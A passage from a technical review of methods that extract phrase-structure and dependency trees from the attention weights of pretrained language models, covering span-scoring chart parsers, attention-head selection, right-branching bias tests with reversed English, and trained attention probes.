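A syntactic distance depends only on the two words beside a gap, so one misleading pair can break up a long phrase. Later methods instead score whole spans, meaning any stretches of neighbouring words, and look for the tree whose spans have the best total score. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences among Sentences* (2024) describes this as the general scheme of parsers that learn without treebank trees. How to score a span from attention is still an open question. Researchers have tried comparing the attention rows of its words and using the weights between those words directly.

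### The cost of a span

Kim, Li and Lee (2021), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, kept the assumption that Kim and colleagues made in 2020, that words in the same phrase have similar rows in the attention matrix. But they applied it to every pair of words in a span, not just to neighbours. If $f(x,y)$ is the Hellinger or Jensen-Shannon distance between the rows of words $x$ and $y$, and the span from word $i$ to word $j$ has $m$ words, its cost is the average distance over all its pairs:

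$$c(i,j) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \le x < y \le j} f(x,y)$$

The best tree for a span has a total cost $C$, which is the span's own cost plus the total costs of its two parts, for the cheapest way of splitting it:

$$C(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min_{i \le k < j}\left[C(i,k) + C(k+1,j)\right]$$

Single words cost nothing. A chart parser then uses the CKY algorithm to find the cheapest tree for the whole sentence.

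Here are some invented distances between the rows of the example sentence:

| | cat | chased | a | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **cat** | | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **chased** | | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **a** | | | | 0.20 |

The distance between "cat" and "chased" is a little too small. The gap method therefore makes its first split between "chased" and "a", where the distance is 0.40, and returns [[[The cat] chased] [a mouse]]. The chart parser also uses the large distances from "The" to "chased" and from "cat" to "a" and "mouse". "Chased a mouse" has an average distance of 0.33 and "The cat chased" one of 0.38. The whole sentence has an average of 0.45, which is part of every total:

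| First split | Left part | Right part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The / cat chased a mouse | 0 | 0.96 | 1.42 |
| The cat / chased a mouse | 0.20 | 0.53 | **1.19** |
| The cat chased / a mouse | 0.58 | 0.20 | 1.23 |
| The cat chased a / mouse | 1.03 | 0 | 1.48 |

The tree with the lowest score is the correct one. Averaging over more pairs reduces the effect of a single bad distance, but it can't help if the assumption is wrong. With Hellinger distances, the chart parser turns the first example matrix, where nearly every word attends most to its governor, into [The  mouse]], in which only the whole sentence is a correct phrase.

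Kim, Li and Lee also tried scoring a span by the average distance between each word's row and the span's mean row. This performs about as well.

### Twenty attention heads, nine languages

To combine attention heads, Kim, Li and Lee parsed the validation sentences with each head and kept the 20 heads whose trees best matched the annotated ones. Each of the 20 then produced a tree for a new sentence. The researchers converted each tree back into syntactic distances, where the distance at a gap between words is the total score of the smallest phrase containing that gap. They averaged the distances over the 20 trees and split the sentence at the largest values.

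They tested both changes on the Penn Treebank. These are the F1 scores for XLNet-base, including their own run of the gap method:

| | Best attention head or layer | Twenty attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Distances at single gaps | 39.0 | 42.9 |
| Average distance over all pairs | 39.7 | 46.4 |

Scoring spans adds less than a point by itself, but 3.5 points when several attention heads contribute. This brings the score to 46.4, seven points above the right-branching baseline, without using the right-leaning term that raised the gap method to 48.3. XLM, which was trained on 100 languages, scored 47.7 in English, higher than any of the English-only models.

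The researchers then parsed eight other languages. The table shows the scores of XLM-R, another multilingual model, on seven of them using the mean-row cost. The last column shows the scores of the grammar that Yamaki and colleagues trained in 2026 on unannotated text in each language.

| Language | Right-branching baseline | XLM-R, attention heads chosen on that language | XLM-R, attention heads chosen on English | 2026 grammar |
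|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 15.4 | 45.1 | 43.7 | 33.7 |
| French | 26.4 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 50.9 |
| Hebrew | 30.0 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| Hungarian | 12.7 | 43.4 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Korean | 19.2 | 54.3 | 48.9 | 37.3 |
| Polish | 34.2 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Swedish | 30.4 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 44.6 |

These languages provide better evidence than English because the right-branching baseline is weak in all of them, and the attention trees beat it by 10 to 35 points. Using English trees to choose the attention heads lowers scores only slightly, except in Korean, so the choice can't depend much on how the test language branches. Many attention heads, mostly in layers 6 to 12, are among the best 20 in several languages.

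In 2021, the attention trees beat the neural grammars of the time in every language but English. The 2026 grammar beats them in French, Polish and Swedish, but is far behind in Basque and Korean. Kim, Li and Lee suspect that language models benefit from processing words in pieces, which carry much of the grammar in languages with many word endings. The models were also trained on far more text than the grammars, which learn from the treebank's own sentences.

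As in the earlier studies, short phrases are easier to recover. The attention trees contain more than half of the noun phrases in every language the researchers could check, but a much smaller share of the verb phrases.

### Ranking attention heads without annotated trees

All these scores depend on annotated trees to select the attention heads. In *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, Li, Kim and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by parsing unannotated sentences with every head and ranking the heads by the cost of their best trees. A low cost should mean that a head groups words clearly.

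Applied directly, this idea fails. If every word attends to the full stop, all the rows are identical, every tree costs nothing, and this useless attention head comes first. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance $x$ between the two parts of a span, which rewards splits between dissimilar parts. But this favors attention heads whose rows have nothing in common, such as one where each word attends to the next. For two such words, the Hellinger distance to their mean row is 0.54 and the distance between them is 1, so grouping them has a net cost of −0.46, while grouping two identical words costs 0. To limit this effect, the researchers also weighted each span by its share of the sentence's $n$ words:

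$$R(i,j) = \frac{j-i+1}{n}\left(c(i,j) + \min_{i \le k < j}\left[R(i,k) + R(k+1,j) - x(i,k,j)\right]\right)$$

The weighting reduces an attention head's rewards from many short spans. The formula is used only to rank the attention heads, and the original chart parser builds the final trees. Li and colleagues also choose the number of heads without trees. They sort the heads by $R$ and cut the list where the score rises most steeply, between position 30 and three quarters of the way down.

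| Model | 20 attention heads chosen with annotated trees | Ranked without trees | All attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 42.7 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| BERT-large | 44.6 | 38.7 | 33.2 |
| XLNet-base | 46.4 | 42.7 | 42.4 |
| XLNet-large | 46.4 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 45.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.8 | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT-2 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 26.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.8 | 29.1 | 27.2 |

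Without using annotated trees, three of the eight models beat the right-branching baseline of 39.4, by at most 3.3 points. Their trees differ from the baseline's. For example, XLNet-base finds 58% of noun phrases and 31% of verb phrases, while the baseline finds 24% and 71%.

The ranking itself contributes little. It improves on using every attention head by about two points on average, excluding the GPT-2 models, and by only 0.3 in XLNet-base. Most of the structure recovered without annotation comes from pooling many trees. Li and colleagues blame the GPT-2 results on the triangular attention matrix, whose rows differ for reasons unrelated to phrases.

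They ranked the attention heads of multilingual models on English sentences too, and applied them to eight other languages. Oddly, ranking the heads on unannotated sentences of the target language gave worse trees, with an average F1 of 31.9 instead of 34.3 over four models and the eight languages. This suggests that what $R$ measures matches syntax better in English than in the other languages.

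Their scores in other languages can't be compared with those of Kim, Li and Lee. The same extraction from XLM scores 36.7 in French in one paper and 46.0 in the other, although the English scores are identical. The right-branching baseline differs even more, at 1.3 and 26.4. Punctuation lowers the scores of right-branching trees, and Kim, Li and Lee removed it, which probably explains the differences.

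### A grammar learned from the extracted trees

Trees chosen without a treebank may reflect the model's own way of dividing sentences. To examine this, Li and colleagues trained a neural grammar on each model's trees. These trees have no labels, so the grammar had to learn its own word classes and phrase types. They trained the same kind of grammar on the Penn Treebank's trees without their labels, then matched each learned category with the treebank category it overlapped most.

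The word classes were right for 62% to 68% of words with the extracted trees and 66% with the treebank's trees. Even correct trees did not improve the classes, so this similarity is weak evidence about the quality of the extracted trees. The rules for building phrases are better evidence, with an accuracy of 22% to 27% with the extracted trees and 46% with the treebank's trees. Typical errors were grouping a past-tense verb with the noun phrase before it, as in "the cat chased", or a preposition with the verb before it. Li and colleagues did not train a grammar on random or right-branching trees, so it is unclear how much of the 22% to 27% accuracy such trees would also give.

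### Attention inside and outside a span

Zeng and Xiong (2022), in *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models*, dropped the comparison of rows and used the weights themselves. They assume that the words of a phrase attend more to each other than to the rest of the sentence. For a span $X$ of $m$ words in a sentence of $n$ words, the score is the average weight inside the span minus the average weight between the span and the other words:

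$$s(X) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j \in X} \alpha_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{2m(n-m)}\sum_{i \in X,\, j \notin X} (\alpha_{ij} + \alpha_{ji})$$

A chart parser then finds the tree whose spans have the highest total. For the first example matrix, which defeated the comparison of rows, these are the scores:

| Span | Inside | Outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| cat chased | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
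| chased a | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| a mouse | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| The cat chased | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| chased a mouse | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| cat chased a mouse | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The correct tree contains "The cat", "a mouse" and "chased a mouse", with a total score of 0.38. The next-best tree has "The cat chased" instead of "chased a mouse" and totals 0.36. Single words and the whole sentence belong to every tree, so they don't affect the choice. An attention head that links words to their governors can therefore yield good phrase trees, provided the method uses information about which word attends to which.

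Zeng and Xiong also describe a simpler version that needs no chart. It splits each span where the average attention between the two parts is lowest, then repeats this within each part. This version also recovers the correct tree from the example matrix.

With BERT-base, both versions do better than any earlier attention method. Averaging three attention heads, from layers 4, 7 and 9, gives an F1 of 50.9 with the simpler version and 50.4 with the chart parser. The simpler version finds 79% of prepositional phrases, compared with the baseline's 42%, but only 33% of verb phrases. Since the simpler version is as accurate without an exhaustive search, the improvement must come from averaging over whole spans, not from the chart parser.

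Attention to neighbouring words can't explain these scores. If every word attended only to the next one, each possible split would cut one link. The average attention between the two parts would then be lowest at the middle of the span, where there are the most pairs of words between them. Such an attention head would produce balanced trees, which score 18.5 on the Penn Treebank. Next-word attention is therefore a poor baseline here, although it is a strong one for dependency trees.

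The choice of attention heads still matters. Zeng and Xiong used validation trees to pick their three heads, and averaging all 144 instead lowers the scores to 39.6 and 39.2, about the level of the right-branching baseline. They note that this is below the 42.7 reported by Li and colleagues, but that score is for XLNet, and the same paper reports 37.1 for BERT-base. However, selecting the heads takes very little annotation. Averaging the ten heads that ranked best on a single annotated tree gave a score above 49.

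### Retraining the queries and keys

Attention heads in the same layer receive the same word vectors. Their attention weights differ only because each head has its own query and key projections, the matrices that turn a word's vector into a query and a key. Zeng and Xiong therefore froze the rest of BERT and retrained these two matrices on a few treebank trees. For every phrase in a training tree, they converted the scores of the possible splits into probabilities and adjusted the matrices to make the treebank's split more likely.

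| Annotated trees | Retrained projections | Berkeley parser on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.7 | 27.2 |
| 20 | 60.4 | 38.3 |
| 40 | 65.3 | 47.8 |
| 80 | 68.8 | 57.6 |

These scores are averages over several random samples of trees. The Berkeley parser, a leading supervised parser, is built here on the same BERT model and needs far more data to perform at its best. Five more trees were used to choose settings such as the layer, and layer 8 was best.

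Zeng and Xiong joined the projections of all 12 attention heads in the layer into one large head, so the matrices they retrained are larger than those of any single BERT head, with about 1.2 million trainable parameters. The large head scores two words with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ as $h_i W_Q W_K^\top h_j$, divided by a constant, which makes it a classifier for pairs of word vectors in the form of an attention head. The results show that the vectors entering layer 8 contain much of the phrase structure in a form that attention could use, but not that any of BERT's own attention heads uses it.

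With ten trees, the new attention head scores only about four points higher than a selection of existing heads, which scores 49.5 on the same measure. The rest of the improvement comes with more annotated trees. Zeng and Xiong don't report the same retraining on an untrained BERT, which would show how much 1.2 million parameters can learn from the treebank alone.

Increasing the query and key vectors beyond 100 dimensions improved the trees only slightly, and BERT-base's vectors have 64 dimensions. A 2023 summary, *Unsupervised and Few-Shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, describes the retrained matrices as low-rank. A single attention head not much larger than BERT's could therefore produce fairly good phrase trees, but training on text alone has not created one.

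### Comparison with purpose-built parsers

Parsers designed to learn phrase structure from unannotated text are another point of comparison. The table collects scores for the English Penn Treebank. "Sentence" means that F1 is averaged over sentences, and "corpus" means that all phrases are pooled before F1 is calculated.

| Method | Annotated trees used | F1 | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching baseline | none | 39.4 | sentence |
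| Right-branching baseline | none | 39.8 | corpus |
| Li and colleagues, XLNet-base | none | 42.7 | sentence |
| Kim, Li and Lee, XLNet-base | 1,700, to choose attention heads | 46.4 | sentence |
| Zeng and Xiong, BERT-base | 1,700, to choose attention heads | 50.9 | sentence |
| Zeng and Xiong, retrained projections | 80, plus 5 for settings | 68.8 | corpus |
| Compound PCFG (2019) | validation trees, for settings | 55.2 | sentence |
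| Compound PCFG (2019) | validation trees, for settings | 52.4 | corpus |
| Yamaki and colleagues, plain text | settings tuned on the Penn Treebank | 64.6 | sentence |
| Yamaki and colleagues, with paraphrases | settings tuned on the Penn Treebank | 68.1 | sentence |
| Best possible binary trees | all | 84.3 | sentence |

The compound PCFG's scores show that the averaging method can change a result by up to three points, which is enough to affect close comparisons but not the overall conclusion. The best trees from unmodified attention score about four points below the 2019 grammar and 17 below the 2026 grammar.

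Much of the recent progress comes from combining sources of evidence. Shayegh, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, found that different parsers capture different aspects of the structure, and that averaging their trees beat every earlier method. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, trained a compact grammar guided by trees from three other unsupervised parsers and reached 70.2. A smaller version of the grammar guided by treebank trees reached only 73.7, so the quality of the guiding trees explains little of the remaining gap.

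*Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) trains grammars to favor phrases that carry much of a sentence's meaning. The method estimates this from paraphrases written by a large language model, since a sequence of words that stays intact when the sentence is reworded is probably a unit. It uses only the model's text, not its attention weights. It improved five kinds of grammar by an average of 7.85 points across four languages.

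### Large decoders

GPT-2 is still the largest decoder family for which researchers have built phrase trees from attention and scored them against a treebank. No one seems to have published a study equivalent to those above on the much larger decoders of 2024 to 2026. Recent work instead obtains phrase trees from these models' output.

*Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023) had models write out the tree as a string of symbols. Even after fine-tuning on treebank trees, they were less accurate than supervised parsers that score spans. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) gave people and ChatGPT-like models a task that involved deleting words from sentences, and reconstructed phrase trees from what each of them deleted. This behaviour is evidence that large decoders represent phrases, but it doesn't show whether their attention weights contain those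 phrases. GPT-2's low scores don't show this either, because the methods that produced them compare rows of attention weights, which a decoder cuts off at different lengths.

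## Tests for a built-in preference for right-branching trees

English phrase trees tend to branch to the right, so an extraction method biased toward right-branching trees scores well on English even if its input is noise. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, found such a bias in the parser that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2017 with their recurrent language model. Several later papers had reused the parser.

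### A parser that cannot produce every tree

The parser starts with one score per word. It splits the sentence just before the highest-scoring word, then repeats this within each part. But that word is now the first word of the right-hand part, and it still has the highest score there. Since the parser can't split before the first word, it splits that word off on its own.

This does no harm in "The cat chased a mouse". If "chased" has the highest score, the parser separates "The cat" from "chased a mouse", then "chased" from "a mouse", which gives the correct tree. Dyer and colleagues' own example is "some trees grow branches leftwards":

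```
Correct tree:   [[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]]
Parser's tree:  [[some trees] [grow [branches leftwards]]]
```

For the parser to split the sentence after "trees", "grow" must have the highest score. But then "grow" has to stand alone in the next step, so it can't form a phrase with "branches". The parser can't produce any tree in which two phrases open directly after another one closes.

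A five-word sentence has 14 binary trees, and the parser can produce 13 of them. For $n$ words, the number it can produce is

$$a_n = 2a_{n-1} + \sum_{k=3}^{n-1} a_{k-1}\,a_{n-k}, \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 1$$

The first term counts the trees that split off the first or last word, and the sum counts the others, in which word $k$ has the highest score. (The published formula starts the sum at $k=2$, which counts some trees twice.) For ten words, the result is 2,327 of the 4,862 possible trees.

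The preference for right-branching trees is clearest when the scores are random. In "chased a mouse", each word is equally likely to have the highest score. The tree is [chased [a mouse]] if that word is "chased" or "a", and [[chased a] mouse] if it is "mouse", so the right-branching tree is twice as likely. For five words, the fully right-branching tree has a probability of 13/60 and the fully left-branching tree 1/60. A parser that scored the four gaps between words instead would produce each with a probability of 1/24.

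A built-in preference for right-branching trees makes little difference to F1 when the scores are random. In Dyer and colleagues' simulation on the Penn Treebank, random trees biased toward right branching score 19.9, those biased toward left branching 16.8, and those drawn uniformly from all binary trees 18.3. The difference is larger with a trained network. Using scores from an ordinary recurrent language model, Dyer and colleagues got an F1 of 47.0, which fell to 33.8 when they put the highest-scoring word in the left part of each split instead of the right. The bias does not account for all of that drop, because the change also moves every boundary by one word.

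Du, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, converted the same ON-LSTM scores into trees with a biased and an unbiased algorithm. The biased algorithm reached an F1 of 44.2 and the unbiased one 39.0, so the bias added about five points. When they also trained the network on treebank trees, the biased algorithm lowered F1 from 61.3 to 45.5. A built-in bias therefore helps when the scores contain little information about the tree, but lowers accuracy when they contain a lot.

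Dyer and colleagues suggested scoring the gaps between words, or whole spans, instead of the words themselves, but saw no obvious way to get such scores from a language model's activations. Kim and colleagues got gap scores from attention by comparing the attention rows on either side of each gap. They chose this method partly to avoid the bias toward right-branching trees.

### English and reversed English

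Dyer and colleagues' analysis applies to one parser. Huayang Li, Lemao Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, devised a test that works for any model and any extraction method. They reverse the words of every sentence, so that "The cat chased a mouse" becomes "mouse a chased cat The", and mirror its tree. Right-branching English thus becomes a left-branching language with the same words and phrases. They train one model on each version, extract trees in the same way, and take the difference:

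$$B = F_1(\text{English}) - F_1(\text{reversed English})$$

A positive gap means that the method leans to the right, and a negative one that it leans to the left.

The models had the standard BERT-base and GPT-2 designs, and the training text was a million lines of Wikipedia plus the Penn Treebank's training sentences. The researchers tested three ways of extracting trees. The first is Mareček and Rosa's 2018 method, which scores spans by the attention among their words. The second is Kim and colleagues' syntactic distance, without the term they sometimes added to favor right-branching trees. The third is a top-down parser that Wu and colleagues designed for a matrix of how strongly each word affects BERT's prediction of another.

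| Method | Model | English | Reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within spans | BERT | 27.81 | 29.60 | −1.79 |
| Attention within spans | GPT-2 | 27.90 | 23.49 | +4.41 |
| Syntactic distance | BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| Syntactic distance | GPT-2 | 31.09 | 36.29 | −5.20 |
| Matrix-based parser | BERT | 35.82 | 19.52 | +16.30 |
| Matrix-based parser | GPT-2 | 32.39 | 21.99 | +10.40 |

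Of the methods applied to BERT, the matrix-based parser scores highest on English, 11 points ahead of syntactic distance, but lowest on reversed English. Its English score of 35.82 equals the right-branching baseline, so the trees it extracted from this BERT were no better overall than a fixed right-branching tree. The only score in the table that beats the trivial tree for its language is GPT-2's 36.29 on reversed English, where left-branching trees score 35.82.

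### Separating the parser, the features and the model

A gap can come from the parsing algorithm, the type of feature it uses, or the language model. Huayang Li and colleagues used random values to separate these sources. They tested a parsing algorithm by giving it random scores. They tested a type of feature by filling the word vectors or attention matrices with random values and parsing with syntactic distance, which had shown no preference for right-branching trees. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. The gaps are recalculated from the scores because the paper misprints three of the small ones.

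| Input | English | Reversed English | Gap | Gap in Chinese | Gap in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 18.31 | 18.37 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.01 |
| Right-branching baseline | 35.82 | 10.40 | +25.42 | +11.66 | −8.55 |
| Random scores, attention within spans | 21.37 | 21.45 | −0.08 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Random scores, syntactic distance | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 | −0.48 | +0.07 |
| Random scores, matrix-based parser | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 | +10.39 | −8.12 |
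| Random word vectors | 18.39 | 18.29 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.22 |
| Random attention to all words | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Random attention to earlier words only | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 | +4.12 | −3.90 |

The matrix-based parser has a gap of 10.70 on noise. In English, the trees it builds from noise score about eight points higher than random trees. After each split, the parser makes the first word of the right-hand part stand alone. This rule, which it shares with the older parser that Dyer and colleagues examined, explains only part of the gap. Huayang Li and colleagues also ran the older parser on random scores and measured a gap of only 3.22, close to the 3.1-point difference between right-leaning and left-leaning trees in Dyer and colleagues' simulation.

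This may explain an apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues' report that removing the right-branching bias from their parser lowered its score by only 0.9 points. If they removed only the shared rule, most of the bias may have remained. They also used the original BERT, which was trained on far more text, so its scores may have reduced the effect of the parser's bias. Running the modified parser on noise would show how much bias is left.

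A gap of zero doesn't rule out other biases. On random scores, the attention-within-spans method scores three points more than random trees in both English and reversed English. Huayang Li and colleagues suspect that it favors balanced trees. Because balanced trees look the same in a mirror, this preference would show up in a comparison with random trees but not in the reversed-language test.

Neither syntactic distance nor word vectors had shown a lean, so the test of the language models applied syntactic distance to word vectors. The gap was −0.30 for BERT, −2.24 for GPT-2 and +2.50 for a recurrent model. GPT-2 and the recurrent model both process text from left to right, but their gaps have opposite signs, so reading direction alone doesn't determine which way a model's trees lean.

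### Attention restricted to earlier words

The gap of 7.27 for random attention to earlier words affects every GPT-like model, because they all restrict attention to earlier words. As shown earlier for GPT-2, evenly spread attention gives the right-branching tree because the distances between neighbouring rows shrink from left to right. Huayang Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

The right-branching tree scores 35.82 here, but random weights score only 20.44, probably because small random differences easily disrupt the preference for right-branching later in the sentence. With even attention, the Hellinger distance falls by 0.11 from the first gap to the second, but only by 0.01 from the tenth to the eleventh, so small differences can change the order of the later splits.

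The gap of 7.27 is also larger than the benefit of this bias in English, because random attention to earlier words scores about two points more than random trees in English and five points less in reversed English. Two points can't account for the 39.4 that Kim and colleagues got from GPT-2 medium. However, a trained attention head may spread its weight more evenly than random values do, and searching for the best head on English trees could select such a head.

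Training can also reverse the preference. With syntactic distance, the trained GPT-2 has a gap of −5.20, although the same kind of attention matrix favors right-branching trees when its weights are random. This gap must come from attention, because GPT-2's word vectors gave much lower scores. Huayang Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may be partly due to where decoders direct their attention. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that restricting attention to earlier words biases a network toward the beginning of its input. If every word puts most of its attention on the first word, the rows of the matrix are similar throughout the sentence, and the right-branching preference produced by even attention largely disappears.

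That would remove a bias toward right-branching trees but not create one toward left-branching trees. Left-branching languages may also be easier for GPT-like models to learn. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on 192 artificial languages that differed only in word order. The models predicted words better in languages with more left-branching constructions, and placing relative clauses before the noun made the largest difference. In natural languages, models trained on 5 MB of text per language showed no preference, while those trained on 1,000 MB did best on languages with English-like subject-verb-object order. Arzt and colleagues attribute this to the training data. They measured word prediction rather than trees, but their results suggest that GPT-2's gap could change sign with more training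 text.

### Chinese and German

Huayang Li and colleagues repeated the tests with random input in Chinese and German to check that the gaps weren't specific to English. In the Chinese treebank, as in the English one, right-branching trees score higher than left-branching ones, and the gaps for the matrix-based parser and for attention to earlier words are again positive. In the German treebank, left-branching trees score higher, and both gaps are negative. The random input is the same in all three languages, so the methods favor right-branching trees in each, and whether this raises or lowers the score depends on the treebank.

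The researchers say German tends to be left-branching but has right-branching structures too. Punctuation might have contributed to the German result, since it lowers the scores of right-branching trees and they don't say whether they removed it. If it did contribute, that would change what the result shows about German, but not what it shows about the parser.

### How far the gaps can be trusted

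The noise experiments need no trained model, so their results are the most secure. The gaps for trained models are less certain because different random seeds changed GPT-2's English score by up to about 1.5 points. So BERT's gap of −0.30 is no evidence of a branching preference, and the gaps of −1.79 and −2.24 are weak evidence. The gaps of four points or more are harder to attribute to chance.

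The models were also trained on little text, because training a reversed model on a huge corpus was too expensive. With syntactic distance, the BERT trained on this smaller corpus scores 24.93 F1, compared with 32.4 for the original BERT in Kim and colleagues' study. Part of that difference comes from how the two studies average F1. A model that has learned more grammar could give the parser clearer scores, which might shrink the gap.

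Another limitation is that reversed English is not a natural language. Pronouns tend to come before the names they refer to, and answers before questions. If a model learns reversed English less well, its trees may be worse as a result, and the gap between normal and reversed English will look like a preference for right-branching trees. The evidence is mixed on whether models do learn it less well. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small GPT-2 ended training with a loss of 1.81 on reversed text, compared with 0.83 on normal text. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) cites other experiments in which language models learned reversed languages well. Poor learning could inflate the positive gaps for trained models, but it can't explain why GPT-2 gave better trees for reversed English.

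Tuning may also hide a built-in preference. Huayang Li and colleagues chose layers and attention heads using annotated validation sentences. If this process selected heads that favor right-branching trees for English and heads that favor left-branching trees for reversed English, both scores would rise and the gap between them could stay near zero.

### What a fair comparison needs

A natural language that branches to the left avoids the problem of artificial text. Jun Li, Yifan Cao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods*, tested parsers that learn without treebank trees on English and Japanese. These are F1 scores averaged over sentences, for parsers trained on sentences of up to 40 words without punctuation:

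| Trees | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching baseline | 39.58 | 6.43 |
| Left-branching baseline | 8.98 | 20.62 |
| URNNG, a neural grammar | 39.58 | 6.94 |
| PRPN, Shen and colleagues' 2017 model | 45.50 | 17.25 |
| DIORA, which scores whole spans | 47.81 | 35.06 |

PRPN and DIORA look about equally good in English, but only DIORA beats both the left-branching and right-branching baselines in Japanese. URNNG scores the same as the right-branching baseline in English and almost the same in Japanese, so it apparently learned little more than to branch right. Reversing PRPN's built-in preference for right-branching trees lowered its score by more than ten points.

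Training a system on a second language can also help distinguish a built-in preference from a learned one. *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) describes a system that learned from speech and scored 57.10 on English, no better than the 57.11 scored by right-branching trees. When the researchers trained it on Korean, three of five runs moved toward left-branching trees. The system had apparently learned something about each language's branching direction.

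The size of a parser's branching bias may also depend on the data. Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *Tree-shape Uncertainty for Analyzing the Inherent Branching Bias of Unsupervised Parsing Models*, trained parsers on text altered to favor neither left- nor right-branching trees. They found that the remaining bias can vary with sentence length and vocabulary size, so a test on one corpus can't show that a method is unbiased on others.

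For trees from attention, the random-weight control should use the same sentences, extraction method, restriction on attention and search for the best attention head as the trained model. Jun Li and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and spread over several training runs. They also recommend using a standard scoring program, because different ways of computing F1 changed some scores by more than 20 points. Shi and colleagues recommend tuning without annotated trees, or using as few as possible and comparing the result with a parser trained on those same trees.

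## Classifiers trained on attention weights

Averaging attention heads weights them equally, and using only the best one ignores the rest, so both methods miss some of BERT's syntax if it is spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to learn from treebank trees how much each attention head should count. These probes leave BERT unchanged, whereas Zeng and Xiong later retrained queries and keys. The probes find many more governors than any single attention head does, but they are harder to interpret because a classifier trained on trees can learn grammar from the treebank.

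### Two ways of weighting attention heads

The attention-only probe learns one weight per attention head and direction:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the governor of word $j$, and $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in attention head $k$. The weight $w_k$ applies to attention from the candidate governor to the dependent, and $u_k$ to attention from the dependent to the candidate. The symbol $\propto$ means the results are rescaled to sum to 1 over all candidates. BERT-base has $n = 144$ attention heads, so the probe has 288 trained parameters.

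Suppose there are only two attention heads, and the probe has to find the governor of "mouse" in "The cat chased a mouse". Words often attend to their governors in head 1, and verbs attend to their objects in head 2. Training has set $u_1$ to 4, $w_2$ to 5 and the other two weights to 0.

| Candidate | From "mouse" to candidate, attention head 1 | From candidate to "mouse", attention head 2 | Weighted sum | Probability |
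|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| cat | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| chased | 0.25 | 0.60 | 4.00 | **0.75** |
| a | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.18 |

Using attention head 1 alone, the probe would choose "a". With attention head 2 added, it chooses "chased", which is correct. The probe's weights can also be negative, so that attention between two words lowers the score of a link between them.

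The attention-only probe uses the same 288 weights for every pair of words. An attention head that specializes in articles therefore has as much influence on the governor of a verb as on the governor of "the". The attention-and-words probe removes this restriction. It keeps the formula above but computes new values of $w_k$ and $u_k$ for each pair of words:

$$w_k(i,j) = W_k \cdot [v_i\,;\,v_j], \qquad u_k(i,j) = U_k \cdot [v_i\,;\,v_j]$$

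The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ come from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. The square brackets join the vectors end to end, and $W_k$ and $U_k$ are row $k$ of two trained matrices, $W$ and $U$. Multiplying a row by the joined vectors gives the weight for that attention head and direction. For "the" and "cat", the probe can thus give the most weight to attention head 11 in layer 8, which on its own finds the governor of 94.3% of determiners.

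If the GloVe vectors have $d$ dimensions, each matrix has $144 \times 2d$ entries, and the probe has $576d$ parameters. Clark and colleagues don't give $d$. With the common size of 300, the probe would have 172,800 parameters, 600 times as many as the attention-only probe.

### What the scores isolate

Clark and colleagues tested the probes on the Penn Treebank's development section, annotated with Stanford Dependencies.

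| Method | UAS |
|---|---|
| Next-word baseline | 26 |
| Random-weight attention and GloVe | 30 |
| GloVe and distance, without attention | 58 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Attention and GloVe | 77 |

BERT's best single attention head scores 34.5, so learning to combine attention heads adds about 26 points. Word position can't explain the resulting score of 61, so the attention weights must differ according to the words involved. A probe given only distances couldn't distinguish an article from a verb, and would have to use the same distance for nearly every word. The best choice is the next word, which scores 26.

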